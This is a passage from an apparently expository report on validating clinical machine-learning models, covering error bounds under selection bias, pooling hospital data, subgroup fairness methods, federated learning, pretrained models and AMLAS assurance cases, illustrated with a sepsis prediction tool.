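Whatever the mix of poorer and richer people among the region's rural patients, the tool's error rate for them can't exceed 30%. For patients whom the tool gets wrong, φ is 30 / 20 = 1.5 if they are rural and 18 / 10 = 1.8 if they are urban. The factor w raises the error from 10.5% to 13%, and φ raises it to an upper bound of 0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 30% = 21.6%. This is a simplified version of the method, which calculates φ separately for every combination of inputs and outcome and takes the worst group each time, so the real bound can be higher.

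The bound is cautious. In this example, it equals the error the tool would have if everyone in the region were poor. The company might know from regional averages that this is false, but the formula doesn't use those averages to limit the mix of patients.

The method uses the averages to guess which other variables affect selection. It assumes that a patient's chance of entering the data depends on a weighted sum of the candidate variables, and searches for weights that would make the data match the target population's averages. It repeats the search on 1,000 random resamples of the data and keeps the variables whose weights are reliably different from zero. In simulations with All of Us data, its choices scored 0.81, where 1 means it found exactly the right variables.

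The search can't choose the outcome itself, so the method doesn't cover the earlier example in which rural doctors were more likely to transfer patients with sepsis, unless the data include whatever made the doctors transfer them.

Liu and colleagues suggest three diagnostics, including a check for common support and the design effect. To check for common support, an auditor compares the estimated chances of selection in the data and in the target population, which should overlap. The design effect is the sample size divided by the effective sample size. It is 2.3 in the company's example, and a cautious auditor might distrust weights with a design effect well above 10.

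The third diagnostic is a check for missing causes of selection. The auditor trains models on patients with one probability of selection and tests them on patients with a different one. If the results differ widely, the list of selection variables is probably incomplete. All three diagnostics are approximate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove either condition with such limited information about the target population.

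### Testing the bound

The team first tested the bound in a setting where it could measure the true error. It treated 255,612 All of Us participants as the target population and drew biased samples from them, with selection depending on up to five variables such as income, insurance and age. It trained models on these samples to predict diagnoses such as diabetes, calculated the bound from limited information, and compared it with each model's true error among all the participants.

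In 97% of these tests, the bound was at or above the true error, within a small tolerance. The figure for the next best method, ordinary weighting on the known variables, was 82%. With a simpler selection rule, the figures were 91% and 80%.

The comparison favors the bound because the other methods estimate the error itself, and a good estimate will often be slightly too low. On average, the bound was 0.06 above the true log loss, and the other methods were about 0.01 below it. Ordinary weighting is therefore better for estimating the error, but the bound is less likely to make a model look better than it is. The team also kept only tasks in which biased selection raised the model's log loss by at least 0.03, so the tests don't show how often the bound would wrongly suggest that a model generalizes poorly.

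The bound was also imprecise. Its weights had a design effect of about 26, so 1,000 patients provided only as much information as fewer than 40 equally weighted patients would.

The second test used real selection bias. The team trained models on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital data, and treated All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, both datasets had the inputs and the outcome, so the team could compare the bound with the true error. The bound was close, and much closer than the other methods' estimates. A third model predicted death within eight hours, which All of Us doesn't record. The bound suggested that this model would do worse outside the hospital. This is consistent with earlier research on single-hospital death models, but nobody could check the figure.

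Only two tasks could be checked, and the team had chosen them because the models lost accuracy on them. The datasets also use different coding systems for diagnoses, which the team had to match, so some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in labels rather than patient selection.

All of Us does not fully represent the United States population because its participants are volunteers. In *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 310,533 participants with a national survey that invites people at random, and found differences on all ten traits they examined. All of Us participants were older, more often female, better educated and more likely to have health insurance, and they rated their health as worse. *To weight or not to weight* explains that some of the difference is deliberate,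 because the programme recruits more heavily from groups that research has neglected.

Kambara and colleagues calculated weights that brought the participants closer to the national figures on all ten traits, but they acknowledge that other traits may affect who volunteers. The survey also has gaps, since about half of the people invited between 2017 and early 2020 agreed to an interview, and about a third of those invited from 2021 to 2023 did.

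Because All of Us participants are volunteers, the MIMIC-IV test shows that the bound was accurate for them but not necessarily for Americans in general. This doesn't affect the simulated tests, in which All of Us was the target population by definition.

### Where the bound fails

The bound can fall below the true error when samples are small or selection is strong. In both cases some kinds of patient may be missing from the data by chance, so their errors are not counted. In tests on artificial data, the average design effect was 50 with a sample of 1,000, even when selection was weak, but 1.4 with a much larger sample. The bound usually held even in the small samples, but Liu and colleagues advise caution about both the method and the model in such cases.

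They also validated the method mainly on data with a few variables, each with a few categories. For continuous variables, it has to estimate how common each exact combination of values is, which is much harder. In a small experiment with normally distributed variables, the bound underestimated the error as much as the other methods did. Temperature, lactate and age are all continuous, so the company would have to sort them into bands, as the team did for MIMIC-IV, and lose some detail.

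The bound covers only the average error across the target population. Liu and colleagues name bounds for individual subgroups as future work.

### Problems that weighting cannot fix

Weighting and bounding both measure error against the recorded labels, so neither can detect mild sepsis that coders miss at every hospital. If these cases made up 2% of admissions and the tool missed them too, its true error in the region would be 15%, but the company would still calculate 13% because giving a patient a weight of six doesn't correct that patient's label.

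Weighting also can't estimate how the tool would perform with equipment that none of the test patients encountered. The company's rural patients had their blood tested in the city hospitals' laboratories, but most of the region's rural patients would have theirs tested elsewhere.

Weighting also cannot correct for a cause of selection that nobody recorded. For example, the rural patients who reach the city may be those well enough to travel. If the tool were wrong for 20% of them but 35% of rural patients who stay at their local hospital, its error in the region would be about 17.5%. The company would report 13%, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 16.6%, and could not detect the mistake from its data.

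Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, show how to check how much such a cause could matter. The developer assumes that the odds of the outcome in the target population are some multiple of the odds among similar patients in the data, then recalculates the model's error for a range of multiples. The developer can choose the range using outside knowledge, such as a plausible rate of sepsis in the region.

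They tried this on heart surgery patients, using data from 430 people who had declined to join a trial and treating the trial's participants as the target population. Among those who declined, 18.6% died within ten years. The team assumed that the death rate among trial participants could be anywhere from half to twice that figure. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Lower is better, and a model that gave every patient a 50% risk would score 0.25. Without outcomes from the target population, the team could not tell whether the model was useful there.

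The company could avoid much of this uncertainty by collecting outcomes from a modest number of the missing patients. If specialists reviewed 300 randomly chosen admissions of rural patients at their local hospitals, the company could measure the rural error rate to within about 4.5 points. The margin of error on the regional figure would fall from 3.6 points to 1.9, and the company would no longer have to assume that the rural patients who reach the city resemble those who don't.

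## Whether more hospitals or corrected training close the gaps

To reduce the tool's error in rural patients or any other small group, the company could train it on data from more hospitals, change how it learns from the existing records, retrain it at each hospital, or build on a large model pretrained elsewhere. Researchers have tested all four approaches. Most of them raise average accuracy, but they benefit small groups much less consistently.

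### Training on more hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks on 311,400 intensive care stays from four sources: MIMIC-IV, eICU, a Dutch hospital and a Swiss one. The networks predicted death, sudden kidney injury and sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts such as age, but not from drugs or procedures, which depend heavily on how each hospital works. The team trained networks on one source at a time, on three sources with the fourth left out for testing, and on all four. The table gives the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next six hours.

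| Tested on | Trained on the same source | Trained on the best other source | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital | 0.753 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.808 |
| Swiss hospital | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| eICU | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.744 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.831 |

Networks trained on three pooled sources beat the best network trained on a single outside source by 0.014 to 0.024. The practical benefit is larger, because a developer doesn't know in advance which outside source will be best. The network trained only on Swiss data, for example, scored 0.597 on eICU. But the pooled networks did worse at a new source than a network trained on that source's own data.

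Pooling can also make performance worse. On eICU, a kidney injury network trained on MIMIC-IV alone scored 0.842, while one trained on MIMIC-IV and both European hospitals scored 0.804. The pooled networks also tended to overestimate risk at the new source, so a hospital adopting one would have to recalibrate it. The published version of the study, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (2024), concludes that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data. If so, adding one rural hospital may help the company more than adding several more in the city.

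The results also show that a model can appear to transfer well to a new hospital and still perform worse than one trained on that hospital's data. The sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.741 there and 0.764 on MIMIC-IV, but a network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.816 on the same data. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a comparison model on the new hospital's data, where there is enough of it, to find out what score is achievable.

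### When added data does harm

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) describe a trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. More records reduce the errors that come from a small sample, but records from a different hospital introduce a distribution shift. Adding them can therefore lower accuracy overall or for the worst-served group.

Suppose the company wants to estimate the risk of sepsis in patients with suppressed immune systems at a rural hospital. The true risk is 10%, and the company has data on 100 such patients, so chance alone would typically put the estimate off by about three percentage points. The company could add 900 similar patients from a city hospital. If 11% of the city patients have sepsis, the typical error falls to about 1.3 points. If 14% do, perhaps because the city hospital codes sepsis more readily, the pooled estimate is about 13.6% and the typical error rises to about 3.8 points.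 Adding the city patients reduces the typical error only if the two hospitals' rates differ by less than about three points.

That point changes as the local sample grows. With 1,000 local patients, the typical error is already below one percentage point, and adding 900 city patients with a risk of 13% would raise it to about 1.6 points. The same records can still help a hospital with few patients of its own.

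Combining two hospitals' data can also create a shortcut that neither dataset had alone, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. In tests reported in *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second hospital's chest X-rays to the training data lowered performance for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the added X-rays came from the same hospital as the test images, which should have been the most favourable choice.

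### Rules for choosing data

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested several rules for deciding which hospitals to add, using 12 hospitals from eICU with more than 2,000 patients each. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 from another hospital and measured the change in accuracy for all patients and for each racial group.

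Results for a hospital's subgroups were often the opposite of its overall results. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". This group made up about 5% of the hospital's patients, or roughly 21 of the 400 in each test. A single patient could therefore change the group's accuracy by nearly five points, so some of the swings must be due to chance.

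They saw the same pattern in MIMIC-IV, where they treated emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources and predicted death in hospital. Adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions barely changed overall accuracy, but accuracy rose by 1.6 points for White patients and fell by 4.2 points for Black patients. The fall for Black patients is uncertain because only 17 of the urgent admissions were of Black patients. The emergency figures are more reliable, since they cover 2,155 Black patients. Adding urgent admissions to the emergency training data lowered accuracy for this group by 2.1 points, and adding more emergency patients lowered it by 1.0 point.

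Tan and colleagues tested three plausible rules for choosing which hospital's data to add, and all three failed. Accuracy for a subgroup did not reliably improve when they chose the hospital with the highest proportion of that subgroup, or the hospital that could supply the most patients from it. The third rule was to choose the hospital whose patients most resembled the target hospital's. The team measured resemblance by training a model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, since similar patients should be hard to separate, but the resulting score did not predict which additions would help. This seems to conflict with Rockenschaub's conclusion about compatible hospitals, but his team judged compatibility afterwards, from the results. Tan and colleagues' subgroups may also have been too small to reveal a modest relationship.

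Accuracy did track the gap between the share of a subgroup that the model predicts will have the outcome and the share that actually has it. If the sepsis tool flags 4% of rural patients and 9% have sepsis, at least 5% of its predictions for them must be wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest adding data from whichever hospital shrinks this gap most. However, the arithmetic behind the rule also guarantees some of the correlation they found. The rule also requires outcome data for the target subgroup at the target hospital, and a company with that data could test each candidate dataset directly.

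The team recommends choosing data well and then recalibrating, which adjusts a finished model's predicted risks to match observed rates. Their figures support this only in part. With the worst choice of added hospital, accuracy for White patients fell 3.4 points without recalibration but rose 1.2 points with it. For Black patients, recalibration increased the loss from 4.1 points to 5.9, and for the "Other" group from 3.4 to 13.0. Recalibration used 200 patients, and at 11 of the 12 hospitals fewer than one patient in ten belonged to the "Other" group, so the adjustment mostly reflected patients outside that group.

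### Correcting the training

A developer who can't get more data can change how the model learns from the existing data. The simplest method, group weighting, counts each patient from a small group several times. The company could count each of its 100 sepsis cases in patients with suppressed immune systems ten times, but the data would still come from the same 100 people, and the tool might learn patterns specific to them.

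Worst-group optimisation increases the weight of whichever group the model currently predicts worst during training. It multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power of the group's loss times a chosen step size, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. With a step size of 1, the weights become about 40% and 60%, and the second group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than the first's.

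Another method tries to remove demographic information from the model's internal representation of the image, so that the model can't use it as a shortcut. Researchers train a second network to predict the patient's age, sex or race from that representation, and train the model to diagnose disease while making those predictions fail.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compares these methods with ordinary training. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, to detect four findings, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the Boston images, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group optimisation and the removal of demographic information both closed this gap, with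 little change in AUROC.

But the correction made the networks worse in other ways. For the "no finding" label, the networks with the smallest gaps between groups in error rates had the largest gaps in calibration. This is partly unavoidable, because when a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model can't be well calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates. Fairer networks also did worse on other measures of how well they identified the right patients.

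Fairness at the Boston hospital also did not reliably carry over to the others. For 16 combinations of a finding and a patient attribute, the researchers tested whether networks with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and weak in three more. It was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by combined sex and race in detecting collapsed lung. Overall AUROC did carry over well in every combination.

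A gap can open when a network is used at a new hospital. One network, trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding", wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often on CheXpert images. On the Boston images, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, a gap that balancing on the CheXpert data could not have revealed.

The researchers then tested eight rules for choosing a network using only the Boston data, across 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and attribute. Networks whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, removing demographic information did best.

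### What it means when a network can infer race

That result suggests that a network's ability to infer demographic attributes is a warning sign, and networks are very good at inferring them. In a test on 480 X-rays reported in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists barely beat chance at guessing patients' race. CheXzero, a model not trained for the task, identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and women with an AUROC of 0.92.

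How well race can be predicted from a model's internal features is an unreliable warning sign of gaps between subgroups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small diagnostic networks on features from different layers of Rad-DINO, a large pretrained X-ray model. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers (AUROC 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers), yet the networks that used the early layers had the largest gaps between subgroups.

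The first study mainly measured error rates at one threshold, whereas Gupta's team compared AUROC on test patients resampled to balance the groups. A network that encodes race might well shift one group's scores up or down without ranking its patients any worse. Gupta's study also used a single hospital. A developer can conclude only that it should measure the gaps themselves, at more than one hospital, as well as what the network encodes.

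### Thresholds, and making everyone worse off

Some gaps can be closed without new training. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray classifiers from nine public pretrained networks and compared racial groups within each of two American hospitals. They found no statistically significant racial difference in AUROC for any classifier at either hospital. When all racial groups shared one threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and for 54 at the other, by a median of six. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

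The same held for 299 further classifiers, including some that used a network pretrained on racially balanced data and some that used a network with random settings and no pretraining. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining. They didn't test whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps, and using them would require reliable records of race. Thresholds may instead be set by other features, such as the X-ray view, which a radiology department always knows. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work in which separate thresholds for different views narrowed a racial gap in missed disease.

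The lack of a significant AUROC difference is also weaker evidence for small groups than for large ones, and only 552 of the test patients with a recorded race were Hispanic. The comparison also would not have revealed errors in the hospitals' own labels.

Corrected training can also narrow a gap by lowering accuracy for the groups that were doing well. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* notes that some methods reduce performance for the majority, or even for everyone. A developer who uses such a method knowingly gives some patients worse predictions than they could have received.

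Newer methods try to avoid the loss. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes one that trains a model to be equally certain of its diagnoses across subgroups defined by several attributes at once. In a skin cancer test, the gap in sensitivity between subgroups fell from 50 points to 26 while AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. In a glaucoma test, the gap fell from 41 points to 31. Even a 26-point gap still makes the tool unsafe for patients in the subgroups with lower sensitivity.

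Any method that corrects for several attributes at once soon has too few patients in each combination. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead group images by appearance and optimise across those groups. On a benchmark they designed, their method reduced gaps between demographic groups without using demographic labels in training, which would suit hospitals that don't record race.

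Correction methods aimed at differences between hospitals have done no better than those aimed at patient groups. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five training methods that favour patterns common to all the training hospitals, and none consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data. Worst-group optimisation, which treated each data source as a group, came closest. It was significantly better in two of 12 tests and never significantly worse, but the team used a loose significance threshold, and chance alone would often produce one or two such results. Another method raised AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 at the Swiss hospital but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU.

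### Retraining at each hospital

In the sepsis results above, adding the test hospital's own data to the other three sources raised AUROC by 0.033 to 0.066, far more than any of those methods did. Networks trained on all four sources also beat those trained on local data alone, by 0.055 at the Dutch hospital, which had the fewest stays, but by only 0.003 on eICU, which had the most. A small hospital therefore has the most to gain from combining its records with those of other hospitals.

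The importance of local retraining depends on what the model predicts. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a hospitalised child will need intensive care. Models trained on data from many hospitals had done very well on other patients from a multi-hospital dataset, but did much worse at a single hospital, where models built the same way from local data did very well. The researchers point out that a child's chance of going to intensive care depends on the hospital's free beds and nurses as well as on the illness.

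Small hospitals have trouble training or adapting models on their own data alone. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) reports that a hospital needs a large sample of its own before a locally trained model comes close to one trained on other hospitals' pooled data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes a commercial tool that three Dutch hospitals use, each with a version adapted to its own data. The researchers call this adaptation slow and costly, and say that hospitals with little data may struggle to get good results from it.

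Retraining a model for a whole hospital also may not help the hospital's small patient groups, because they have as little influence on the new version as on the old one. Rockenschaub's team compared hospitals but not the patient groups within them.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals without moving their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends the updated settings to a central server. The server averages the settings and sends them back, and the process repeats many times. Federated learning could save the company some of the legal work of collecting records, but the hospitals would still have to agree to take part and to record the same things in the same way.

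Rockenschaub and colleagues cite imaging studies in which federated learning improved performance at new sites much as pooling does. Because federated learning is a substitute for pooling, a developer should not expect it to do much better than the pooled networks did. Evidence from real use is more limited. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, judged that a federated model it examined still needed validation across real hospitals. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* reports that most studies of models combining several kinds of data give only overall performance, so these studies can't show whether any method helped a subgroup.

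Federated learning does not solve the problem of small groups. The server usually weights each hospital by its number of patients, so a rural hospital with 3,000 patients would have about 3% as much influence as a city hospital with 100,000. Groups that no participating hospital treats are still missing from the data. Wrong labels also become harder to find, because the company can no longer read one hospital's notes to check whether it codes sepsis the way the others do.

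### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of images or records, usually without diagnostic labels. They then train a small additional network for the diagnosis they want. Because pretraining can use data from many hospitals, the model might learn to accurately represent patients who are rare at any one of them.

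More accurate models have not reliably had smaller subgroup gaps. Gupta's team compared three ways of building a diagnostic network on top of Rad-DINO. The most elaborate was the most accurate for all eight findings and raised the AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855, but it narrowed some subgroup gaps and widened others. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) reports that most of the models compared showed some bias by age or sex. The one model with no significant gap, a general-purpose network called DINOv2, also had the lowest typical score, so the absence of a gap mainly reflected worse performance for everyone. Training on all patients usually worked better than training on one sex or age group.

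CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, did poorly on subgroups outside its training data. On 666 images from Stanford, its overall accuracy was comparable to or better than that of three radiologists, but its miss rate varied more between groups than theirs did. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that on Spanish X-rays, the miss rate differed by more than five percentage points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 of the 48. The model used a single threshold for all groups, which probably explains part of these gaps, and some findings had only about 100 cases.

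*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a brain scan model had similar AUROCs across age, sex and race for patients at NYU Langone, a New York health system. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers, on two types of scan. Most of the pretraining scans came from one manufacturer, Siemens, and pretraining on more scans might not close these gaps unless they came from other manufacturers' machines.

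Tests also tend to overstate how well pretrained models work elsewhere, because the pretraining data often include the public collections that researchers use for testing. Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on the list of images used to pretrain Rad-DINO. They repeated their main comparisons without the models known to have been pretrained on test images. A developer who tested Rad-DINO on CheXpert would be testing it on images from its pretraining data, even if the developer had never trained on them.

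These tests all used images. The company would need similar tests on records from hospitals that contributed no pretraining data before it could assume that a large model would close its rural gap.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A gap caused by a shared threshold is the easiest to fix. The company can change the threshold or recalibrate the tool for rural hospitals, which requires some local outcome data but no retraining.

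If the group has too few examples, the best remedy is to add more of its patients from hospitals that measure and code data in a similar way. Since none of the simple selection rules worked, the company should train a version of the model with each candidate hospital's data and test each version on a reviewed sample of the patients the company wants to help. Group weighting and worst-group optimisation are worth trying while it waits for more data, provided it tests the result at a hospital outside the training set.

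More data can worsen a model's reliance on a shortcut, especially if the new hospital has a very different rate of disease. It is better to collect data from patients with and without the disease at the same hospitals over the same period, as DeGrave's team did for COVID-19. Removing demographic or hospital information from the model can also help, but some of it may be medically relevant. For example, sex affects breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it would be less accurate.

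Neither importance weights nor any of the training methods can correct a wrong label. Worst-group optimisation could add to the damage, because a group with many random label errors has a high loss that no model can reduce, and the method would keep giving that group more weight. The company would have to relabel a sample and train on the corrected records.

An absent group is the easiest gap to diagnose but the hardest to fix, because neither weighting nor federated learning can supply the missing patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports benefits from adding synthetic images to chest X-ray training data. However, a generator learns from real patients, so it can produce more examples of a rare group but has no information about how disease looks in a group missing from its training data. The company needs children's records to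 make the sepsis tool work for children, and until it has them it should keep the tool off children's wards.

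## How to argue that a dataset is sufficient

A company that followed all this advice would still have to persuade hospitals and regulators that its data were good enough. A good test result doesn't prove this by itself, because the test data may have the same faults as the training data. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often write an assurance case for a similar purpose. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. The sepsis company would have to argue that its dataset is sufficient, meaning good enough for the tool to meet stated safety requirements in a stated setting.

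### The parts of the argument

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain the standard notation in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Developers draw the argument as a diagram that branches down from one main claim. For the sepsis tool, the main claim might be that the data are sufficient for adults admitted to the region's ten hospitals. The context describes where and how the claim should hold, such as which blood analysers the hospitals use and whether a nurse checks each alert. The context affects how good the data must be, because a tool that only reorders a nurse's list can tolerate more errors than one that starts antibiotics automatically.

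The strategy is the reasoning that connects smaller claims to the larger one they support. For example, the company could argue hospital by hospital, claiming that the data suffice for each of the ten. It keeps dividing claims until it can support each one directly with evidence, such as a count of cases or a test result. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, for instance that rural patients who reach the city hospitals resemble those who don't. If that is false, the claim about rural patients is unsupported even if every count and test result is correct.

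### The data stage of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to machine learning. The method, from the University of York, has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, it gives developers a template argument to fill in with their own evidence.

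The safety requirements come before the data. For example, doctors and the company might agree that the tool must find at least 80% of sepsis cases across the region and at least 75% at each hospital and in each named subgroup. Setting such figures is hard. Paterson and colleagues report that when another team applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe.

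In the data stage, the top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. To support it, the developer has to show both that the data requirements are right and that the data meet them. A developer that required only 4,000 sepsis cases for training could meet that requirement without including any rural patients. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can't guarantee a safe model, so the developer has to show only that the requirements make one possible.

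They ask developers to set requirements for four properties:

- **Relevance** is how closely the data match the setting where the model will work. A tool for British hospitals, for example, should learn from X-rays taken on the types of machine those hospitals use. A developer who uses American records for a British tool should state how patients, policies and equipment differ.
- **Completeness** is how well the data cover the range of conditions the model will meet. For a model of survival in liver failure, one requirement might be that the patients' bilirubin levels span a stated range. The term has nothing to do with blank cells, although other researchers use it that way.
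- **Accuracy** covers measurements and labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote.
- **Balance** is how the data are distributed between outcomes and between kinds of patient. Their example is a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts acute kidney failure, whose training patients were 93.6% male.

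The developer needs three separate datasets. One team trains the model on development data and compares versions on internal test data. A second team collects verification data, looking for realistic cases in which the model might fail, and hides them from the first team. Paterson and colleagues add that verification data need not be complete or balanced, because they should over-represent difficult cases. The developer therefore couldn't use results on verification data to estimate the tool's average performance in the region without weighting the patients.

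### The argument for the sepsis tool

The table shows how the company might fill in the template for its records from the two city hospitals. The thresholds are invented.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every hospital's lactate readings are within 5% of the city laboratories' readings for the same blood | 50 blood samples from each of the other eight hospitals, tested in both places | Doctors elsewhere order the test for different kinds of patient |
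| Completeness | The training data have at least 100 sepsis cases for each combination of age band and urban or rural home | A count of cases in each combination | The list omits an important group, such as women who have just given birth |
| Accuracy | The labels miss no more than 10% of true sepsis cases | Two specialists' review of 500 random admissions from each partner site | The specialists can't find symptoms that nobody wrote down |
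| Balance | The sepsis rate at one partner site is no more than 1.5 times the rate at the other | The recorded rates at both sites | The rates differ between wards that use different equipment |

If seven of the eight laboratories pass the lactate check and one rural laboratory's readings are 15% too high, the company could divide them by 1.15 before the tool uses them, then repeat the check.

Completeness is harder to achieve. The training set has 4,000 sepsis cases, which might divide as follows.

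| Home | Aged 18 to 64 | Aged 65 to 85 | Over 85 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 1,520 | 2,052 | 228 | 3,800 |
| Rural | 80 | 108 | 12 | 200 |

The dataset fails the requirement for rural patients under 65 and rural patients over 85. Checking each feature alone would miss this, because there are more than 100 rural cases and more than 100 cases over 85. Each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 road signs, for which three further features (weather, time of day and how much of the sign is hidden) produce 16,856 combinations. They accept that full coverage is usually impossible and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why each is tolerable.

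The 1,000 admissions reviewed to check label accuracy would include about 50 recorded sepsis cases. If the specialists found three more that the coders had missed, the labels would have missed three of 53 cases, or about 6%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 15%, so this result would not be enough to show that the labels pass. The company would need to review about 5,000 admissions to be reasonably sure that the figure was below 10%. If all three missed cases came from hospital B, which would be expected to have only ten of the recorded cases, B's coders would have missed three of 13, or about 23%.

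The data fail the balance requirement because hospital A recorded sepsis in 8% of admissions and hospital B in 2%. A gap like this helped lead the networks in the pneumonia study to use the hospital as a shortcut. The requirement could instead be equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, much as Paterson and colleagues ask for equal numbers of each road sign in their worked example. The company could meet it by discarding 18 of every 19 patients without sepsis, but that would multiply the odds of sepsis in the data by 19. The tool would then give a patient with a true risk of 5% a predicted risk of 50%, unless the company corrected its predictions afterwards.

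The company therefore can't yet support its claim for the ten hospitals. It could collect more data, narrow the claim or argue that the shortfalls don't matter. Hawkins and colleagues allow justified shortfalls because some data are impractical to collect, such as film of a child running in front of a fast car. A developer can misuse this allowance, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that the missing cases wouldn't change the result.

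### What manufacturers do, and the NHS guidance

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared AMLAS with practice at two manufacturers. One makes software that reads mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both got their data from partner healthcare organisations. They accepted the ideas behind the four properties but had not set requirements under them, and relied mainly on performance measures such as sensitivity and AUROC. The second manufacturer trained its model on 75% of its data and tested it on the rest, and said that separate verification data might be hard to obtain. Two companies can't represent the industry, but their approach resembles the usual one in the studies described earlier.

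Laher and colleagues also wanted anyone justifying a dataset to explain why it is sufficient for patient subgroups missing from the model's training data. The researchers and manufacturers could not agree on which of the four properties should cover distribution shift.

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts AMLAS to medicine. Published by NHS Digital, which was then responsible for the English health service's IT, it warns manufacturers not to assume that historic data from the target healthcare pathway are unbiased. Different professionals create the records over many years while equipment, procedures, patients and diseases change, and each change can introduce bias. A complete set of past records from all ten hospitals would seem to be the strongest dataset the company could obtain, but its labels could still miss mild sepsis.

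NHS Digital noted that "bias" is not one of the four AMLAS properties, so manufacturers have to look for it under each of them. It recommended safety requirements specific to bias, for example between ethnic groups. It also cautioned that a model with high overall performance may recognise rare conditions poorly. It wanted doctors and other health professionals to judge whether the data were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Distribution shift has its own safety requirement, which the manufacturer must continue to meet after launch.

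As of July 2026, the guidance was marked as last edited on 2 February 2023. NHS England is revising the separate clinical safety standards that manufacturers follow when writing safety cases for health software. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address AI. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

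### Finding hazards in diabetes records

A developer can't tell from the four properties which shortfalls could injure someone. In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) looked for such shortfalls in a tool that predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of high blood pressure. A false alarm could lead to unnecessary drugs with side effects, and a missed case could end in a heart attack or stroke.

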